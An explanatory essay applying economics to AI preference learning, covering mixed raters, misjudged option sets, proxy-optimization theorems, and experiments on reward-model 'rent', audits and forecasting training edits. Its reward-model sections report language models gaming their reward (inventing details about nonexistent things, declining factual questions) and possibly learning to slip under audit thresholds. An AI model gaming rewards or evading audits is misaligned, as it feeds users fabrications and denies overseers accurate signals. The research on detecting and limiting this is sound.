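### Remedies for mixed raters

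Aouad and colleagues' remedy, the sign estimator, changes only the loss. It fits scores to predict as many picks correctly as possible, ignoring how confident each prediction is. The scores rank answers by their average value if raters' tastes are symmetric, meaning that a rater is as likely to value any answer a given amount above its average as the same amount below. The bell curves that economists usually assume meet this condition.

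A test of the sign estimator used 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, with a language model playing 200 people based on their survey responses. If the true average taste and the estimated one are drawn as arrows, the angle between them is zero for a perfect estimate. The sign estimator reduced this angle from 63° to 41°, and reduced the share of pairs on which the fitted model disagreed with the average person from about 12% to 8%. It also did better than a method that tracks individual raters and sorts them into groups.

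The simulated tastes were not exactly symmetric, which is encouraging. However, Yao and colleagues found that language models playing members of a community vary less than the real members do. The sign estimator also fails in the 70/30 example, where tastes are far from symmetric. Option 1 wins 51% of comparisons there, so a method that correctly predicts as many picks as possible will choose it too.

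Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when raters disagree about the answer. They tested these models on the Anthropic data without labels showing which raters were judging helpfulness and which harmlessness. In one version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness data. When it trained on both, the text explained 53%, which suggests that something unrecorded was affecting the raters' choices.

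They also used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that gave each answer a range of scores did so 32% of the time when ranking by the average score, but only 13% when ranking by the bottom 1% of the range. The improvement therefore came from the cautious ranking, not from the ranges alone. The model with ranges judged helpfulness correctly 66.2% of the time under either ranking, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The cautious ranking gives something close to a veto to whoever likes an answer least, which makes sense for dangerous instructions but less sense for matters of taste.

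Developers can also choose a different voting rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, designed training losses that approximate two other rules. The Copeland rule ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in majority votes, and the Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. Both would put A first in the example with three answers. Neither would help the minority in the 70/30 example, because both ignore how much each person cares.

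### When the robot misjudges the options

A developer who asks a rater to compare two answers knows exactly which options the rater considered, unless the rater didn't read both in full. The developer knows much less about the options people considered when a system learns from their everyday behavior or from demonstrations of a task.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The housing model had the same flaw, because it treated families' exclusion from an area as dislike of it.

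Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path available to her, and a robot inferred from it how much she disliked lava and long journeys. The robot then planned its own path. Its regret is how much worse this path was than the one planned by a robot that knew her real options, judged by her true preferences. Negative regret means the error led to a better path. The table gives the average regret over 24 runs for each kind of error.

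| The robot's list of her options | Was the best path open to her? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some wrongly added | Yes | 0.00 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some wrongly added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a typical run showed no harm. When the best path was open to her and the robot's list was only too short or too long, the harm and benefit cancelled out on average, because a wrong list sometimes made the robot more confident of the truth. The 2.06 in the bottom row comes from a few very bad runs, the worst with a regret of 24.7. It is a rough estimate because there were so few runs, and its standard error is about 1.3.

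The worst errors occur when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, she can demonstrate only two paths, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list omits the path she rejected and includes several shorter, safer paths that she couldn't have taken. The robot therefore infers that she likes lava and long journeys, when she actually dislikes both.

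Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume a long list of options. If the list includes everything the person could have done, it will also include the worse options she rejected, and her choice won't look like the worst. But this works only if she had at least two options. In the housing example with two areas, the families whom landlords turned away had only one, and assuming a longer list reversed the sign of their estimated taste for clean air.

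*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) suggests another approach, which is to estimate what people believe is possible along with what they want. Two simulated people compared parts of a robot's route towards the same goal. One believed the robot could move through walls and the other did not. The researchers assumed that each person judged a partial route by its rewards so far plus the rewards she expected to follow. They estimated those expectations separately and recovered the same reward function from both people, despite their different beliefs. However, the simulated choices followed exactly the rule that the method assumes, and real people's choices may not.

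Economists have a simpler remedy when people make the same kind of choice repeatedly. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an analyst can replace the unknown list of options with those a person has chosen before. If a commuter has used three of the 200 possible routes to work, the analyst compares only those three. One condition is that her chance of picking each route stays the same from day to day, which rules out learning and changes in taste.

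*Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) cites a 2021 survey of this research, which points out that an analyst who knows people's tastes but not their options may still be unable to calculate how well off they are. For example, a robot that knew exactly how much the shopper liked peanuts would still need to know that she had missed the cheaper packet before it could work out how much she would gain from seeing it.

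### No prices, but more control

House buyers pay for what they want, so an economist can measure in money how much they want it. Because raters give up nothing when they pick one answer over another, a difference of 2 between two answers' scores has no natural unit, and developers infer it only from how often raters agree.

That inference depends on the curve that converts score differences into probabilities. Suppose raters choose at random on a fifth of the questions because they are tired. An answer vastly better than its rival will then win only 90% of comparisons. The logit formula converts this into a score difference of log(9), or about 2.2, however large the true difference is.

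Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, learns the curve from the data instead of assuming a particular one, by adapting methods that economists developed from the 1970s onward. These methods can't recover the scale of the scores, but the scale isn't needed because Kallus fixes in advance how far training may move the chatbot from its original behaviour. The method assumes that one curve fits every pair, so it doesn't solve the problem of raters who agree about some answers and are deeply divided over others.

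Developers could add something like a price to each option, as the survey about life stories did by giving each life an income. For chatbot answers, this could be a waiting time or a subscription fee, although raters might not take a hypothetical fee seriously.

On the other hand, developers can randomize what raters see, whereas nobody can assign families to houses at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend giving the experts' technical prompts to other people and generating pairs of answers that differ only in one feature, such as tone. A drawback of randomizing prompts is that people without medical training may not be able to tell whether a medical answer is right.

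### Showing or telling an AI what you want

People can also describe their preferences to an AI system in words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared this with letting the system learn from their choices. They asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants then made 13 new choices themselves, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted them.

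| What the model had to go on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided neither choice was between lotteries where one was obviously better. The AI-written instructions did nearly as well as the choices themselves, so words can apparently convey almost as much as choices, but people found such instructions hard to write. Theirs averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's.

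The advantage of choices was small. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, written instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants were also bad at telling which method worked better for them. When they had to pick one for the agent to use, 56% of those for whom the method made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly better than guessing.

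Lotteries are an easy case for learning from choices because each has a few prizes with known probabilities, and the model has all the information the person has. Chatbot answers differ in many ways at once, so Yao and colleagues prefer to ask about values directly. Ellis and Huang's test also treats the person's later choices as the correct answers. If someone makes the same mistake in both sets of lotteries, the test rewards a model for copying it and penalizes a model that follows their better-considered instructions.

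Ellis and Huang also gave models both a person's choices and instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

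## Acting on an estimate of values that leaves attributes out

Suppose houses in some city sell for $12,000 more on streets with ten more trees. Buyers pay $2,000 of that for the trees and $10,000 for the lighter traffic on those streets. A planner with no traffic data concludes that each tree is worth $1,200 to each household, six times the true figure of $200.

This figure still predicts sale prices well as long as leafy streets stay quiet. But suppose the city acts on it and spends $4,000 per household to plant ten trees on every busy street. The city expects a net gain of $8,000 per household but gets a net loss of $2,000, because the traffic is still there. After the planting, the predicted price of every house on those streets is also $10,000 too high.

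Reward models can also be used both to predict raters' choices and to train chatbots. If careful answers usually cite sources, a high score for citations helps predict which answer a rater will pick. But a chatbot trained to maximize that score can add citations without becoming more careful.

### Why an optimiser cuts what its objective omits

The city wasted money but did not change the traffic. It could do more harm if trees and traffic control shared a budget. Suppose that cancelling traffic control on a quiet street would pay for five more trees. The planner would estimate a gain of $6,000 per household, because the estimate omits the value of quiet. Each household would actually gain $1,000 from the trees and lose $10,000 from the noise.

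*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how general this danger is. In its model, people want more of every attribute, but resources are limited and each attribute has a minimum level. An AI system maximizes a proxy, an objective that stands in for what people want but includes only some of the attributes. If the system settles at the state it scores highest, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

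Their main theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. The condition is that, for any level of utility u, the states that are feasible and at least as good as u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than u. When the condition holds, for every incomplete proxy and every u, people end up at or below u if a missing attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, so does this guarantee.

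In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Total value is x + y, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. The world starts with 3 of each, for a total value of 6, and a system then maximizes happiness alone. Neth sets the minimum level of beauty at 0, and the table adds two lower minimums.

| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the end | Total value at the end |
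|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

The system gives up ten units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, because beauty has no weight in its objective.

Neth uses the first row to criticize the theorem. If beauty can't fall below 0 and the world starts with 2 of each attribute, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so the incomplete proxy does some good. The theorem's condition also excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although an incomplete proxy can do harm in that case too. Neth proposes instead that some missing attribute must be above its minimum today, and that every feasible world with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than today's. Under this condition, optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than when it started. The example meets the condition if it starts with 3 of each attribute,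 but not if it starts with 2. Like the original theorem, this result concerns the long run and can't be used to predict how soon the harm arrives.

An objective that includes every attribute can still do harm if its weights are wrong, and omitted-variable bias makes them wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off differently than people do. It proves that such a proxy can drive human value down to the worst point on the frontier, the set of outcomes where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. In Neth's example, beauty cannot fall below 0, and an objective that weighs happiness twenty times as heavily as beauty still leads to an outcome with no beauty. The proof shows only that harmful proxies exist, and the paper doesn't estimate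 how likely training is to produce one.

Rewarding a step towards a goal is another way to get the weights wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that stays at the step forever because it earns a small proxy reward for being there. But according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the error of scoring mediocre answers too low can speed up training, which might otherwise stall on them.

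### Reward models as prices

Two papers from autumn 2026 treat a reward model as a set of prices and the language model as a firm that supplies whatever earns the most. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured what they call rent, in the economist's sense of income that no matching value backs:

rent = score from the reward model used in training − score from better reward models

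Both scores were on a common scale. The better score was the average from two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. These two models also labelled the training comparisons. The language models and the reward models used to train them had only 1 to 2 billion parameters and came from two openly available model families, Qwen and Llama. Each of the four pairings had three training runs of 600 steps.

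By the end of training, 41 to 66% of the rise in the training score was rent. True quality, as measured by the larger models, levelled off but hardly fell. This is probably because a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting behaviour, so it doesn't optimise as far as the theorem assumes.

Neither of the reward models used in training could detect whether an answer was correct. The Qwen model gave higher scores to answers with confident details, while the Llama model gave higher scores to answers that showed signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. The researchers tested what the language models had learned with 300 factual questions and 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as invented laws and novels.

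| Language model | Reward model used in training | Factual questions left unanswered | Details made up about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None yet | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The language models' tendency to agree with a user's wrong suggestion barely changed. Neither reward model scored such agreement lower or higher, so training did not encourage more of it.

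### Frequent small fines or rare large ones?

The same researchers then added audits to the runs that paired a Qwen language model with a Qwen reward model. An audited answer got the larger models' score, minus a fine for any rent above a set tolerance. The chance of an audit times the size of the fine was always 1, so the expected fine stayed the same. The economist Gary Becker's theory of crime predicts that all such combinations of chance and fine deter equally well. Two language models from an unrelated family judged how often the final answers beat those from before training.

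| Audits | Share of answers audited | Fine per unit of excess rent | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Random, rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random, intermediate | 5% | 20 | about 71% |
| Random, frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |

Rare, severe fines barely helped, partly because a few heavily fined answers dominated each training update. With more frequent audits, training also used the better score more often, but this probably explains only part of the gain, because auditing 5% of answers without any fine raised the win rate only to 68.0%.

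Targeted audits checked answers that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama one did. They were meant to cover 5% of answers but grew to 8.2% as the language model changed, and each helped about as much as a random audit. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a targeted audit, as if the language model were learning to avoid it, but the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

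These results depend on treating the larger reward models as the truth. If those models and the judges miss the same attribute, the experiment won't detect its loss.

### Forecasting what training will change

When developers find that a reward model rewards a feature too much, they usually edit the model and train again. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of such edits before training. They edited a reward model in eight ways, raising or lowering its reward for headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, and kept an unedited version as a control. They then trained six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of the nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each.

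Their forecast uses answers sampled before training, scored by both the old and the new reward model:

change in a feature ≈ k × covariance of the feature with (new score − old score)

The covariance is calculated across answers to the same prompt, and k reflects how far training moves the model. The alternative forecast starts from each feature's effect on the score, which the researchers measured by deleting the feature from an answer and seeing how much the score fell.

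They set aside two of the edits because answers became extremely long. For the other six, both methods correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the covariance forecast was consistent across starting models. The covariance explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length, while the prices explained 50%. Most of the gap came from length, where the covariance explained 84% and the prices 7%. When a reward model gives headers a higher reward, long answers that contain many headers also score higher, so training makes answers longer, an effect that a list of prices for headers and summaries leaves out.

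The planner needed to know the effect of changing one attribute alone, and the deletion price is closer to that. To predict what training will produce, developers also need to know which other attributes change with it. The covariance forecast also worked for three real replacements of the reward model, where it explained 66% of the changes.

Forecasts of rent stayed accurate for less time. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted ranking of the six edits by rent closely matched the actual ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, so a developer who chose an edit after a short trial would probably have chosen badly. The ranking of the three real replacements did not reverse.

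### What each remedy assumes

One proposal is to keep the AI system uncertain about what people want. A planner who thought a tree might be worth anywhere from $200 to $1,200 could plant a few first and see the results. This works only if some of the possibilities she considers include the missing attribute. If every candidate objective leaves out traffic noise, so does their average, and the system will still sacrifice quiet for trees. Combining reward models has the same weakness. In the audit study, Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding each answer by the lower of its Qwen and Llama scores. Neither model checked facts, and the win rate was 61.4%, lower than with no remedy. A penalty for long answers did worse, at 60.4%.

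Checking outcomes after acting requires a better measure than the one the system is maximizing. Neth suggests a less demanding approach, which is to stop the system when things get worse and then build a better proxy. Someone must still notice the decline, which is difficult if the harm is delayed, and work out whether the system caused it. The system must also let people switch it off.

Limiting optimisation avoids the extremes where an incomplete objective does most harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved that even a little information about what people want can support a proxy that does some good if the system optimises it only gently. They also argue that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective based on outcomes would cause a catastrophe unless its designers supplied an impractical amount of information. Their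 proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the others, so it probably overstates the difficulty of the designers' task. Developers can't use the result about gentle optimisation to work out where to stop with a particular proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter limit, under which the system must leave every missing attribute unchanged, but that is hard to enforce for attributes nobody has identified.

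Observing what people choose after the options change can expose the original mistake. If the city planted trees on a random half of its busy streets, later sales would show that those houses gained $2,000 rather than $12,000. This approach requires that buyers can see what changed and that the first round does no irreversible damage. A large policy may also shift prices, so the new estimate can differ from the old one for reasons other than the original mistake.

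Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regularly updating the proxy can guarantee steady improvement if, at each step, people know which attributes matter most relative to the resources they require, and the system changes the world slowly and without wasting resources. If the system can waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything this method requires. Wang and colleagues cite work on reward models by Lorenz Wolf and co-authors, in which repeated rounds of feedback and training reduced overoptimisation, but by less each time.

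### How economic policy differs

A city usually evaluates a few versions of a planting scheme, once, before people decide whether to go ahead. Residents who know about the traffic can object even if the analysis omits it. In each of the rent experiments, by contrast, the reward model scored about 307,000 answers (600 steps, 64 prompts and 8 answers per prompt), and training pushed the language model towards the ones that scored highest. A search that large is much more likely to find an error that would rarely affect a choice among three proposals.

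Economists also expect contracts to leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes how people deliberately write incomplete contracts and plan to renegotiate them when they know more. It argues that AI designers should likewise plan for an imperfect reward.

Human review is not always enough. Officials may have legal or institutional reasons to continue a failing policy, and a government that chooses every project by the same formula for decades is also optimising a proxy. If an agency always chose the air-pollution rule that cost companies least and gave no weight to health, the air would get dirtier even though people had approved every rule.
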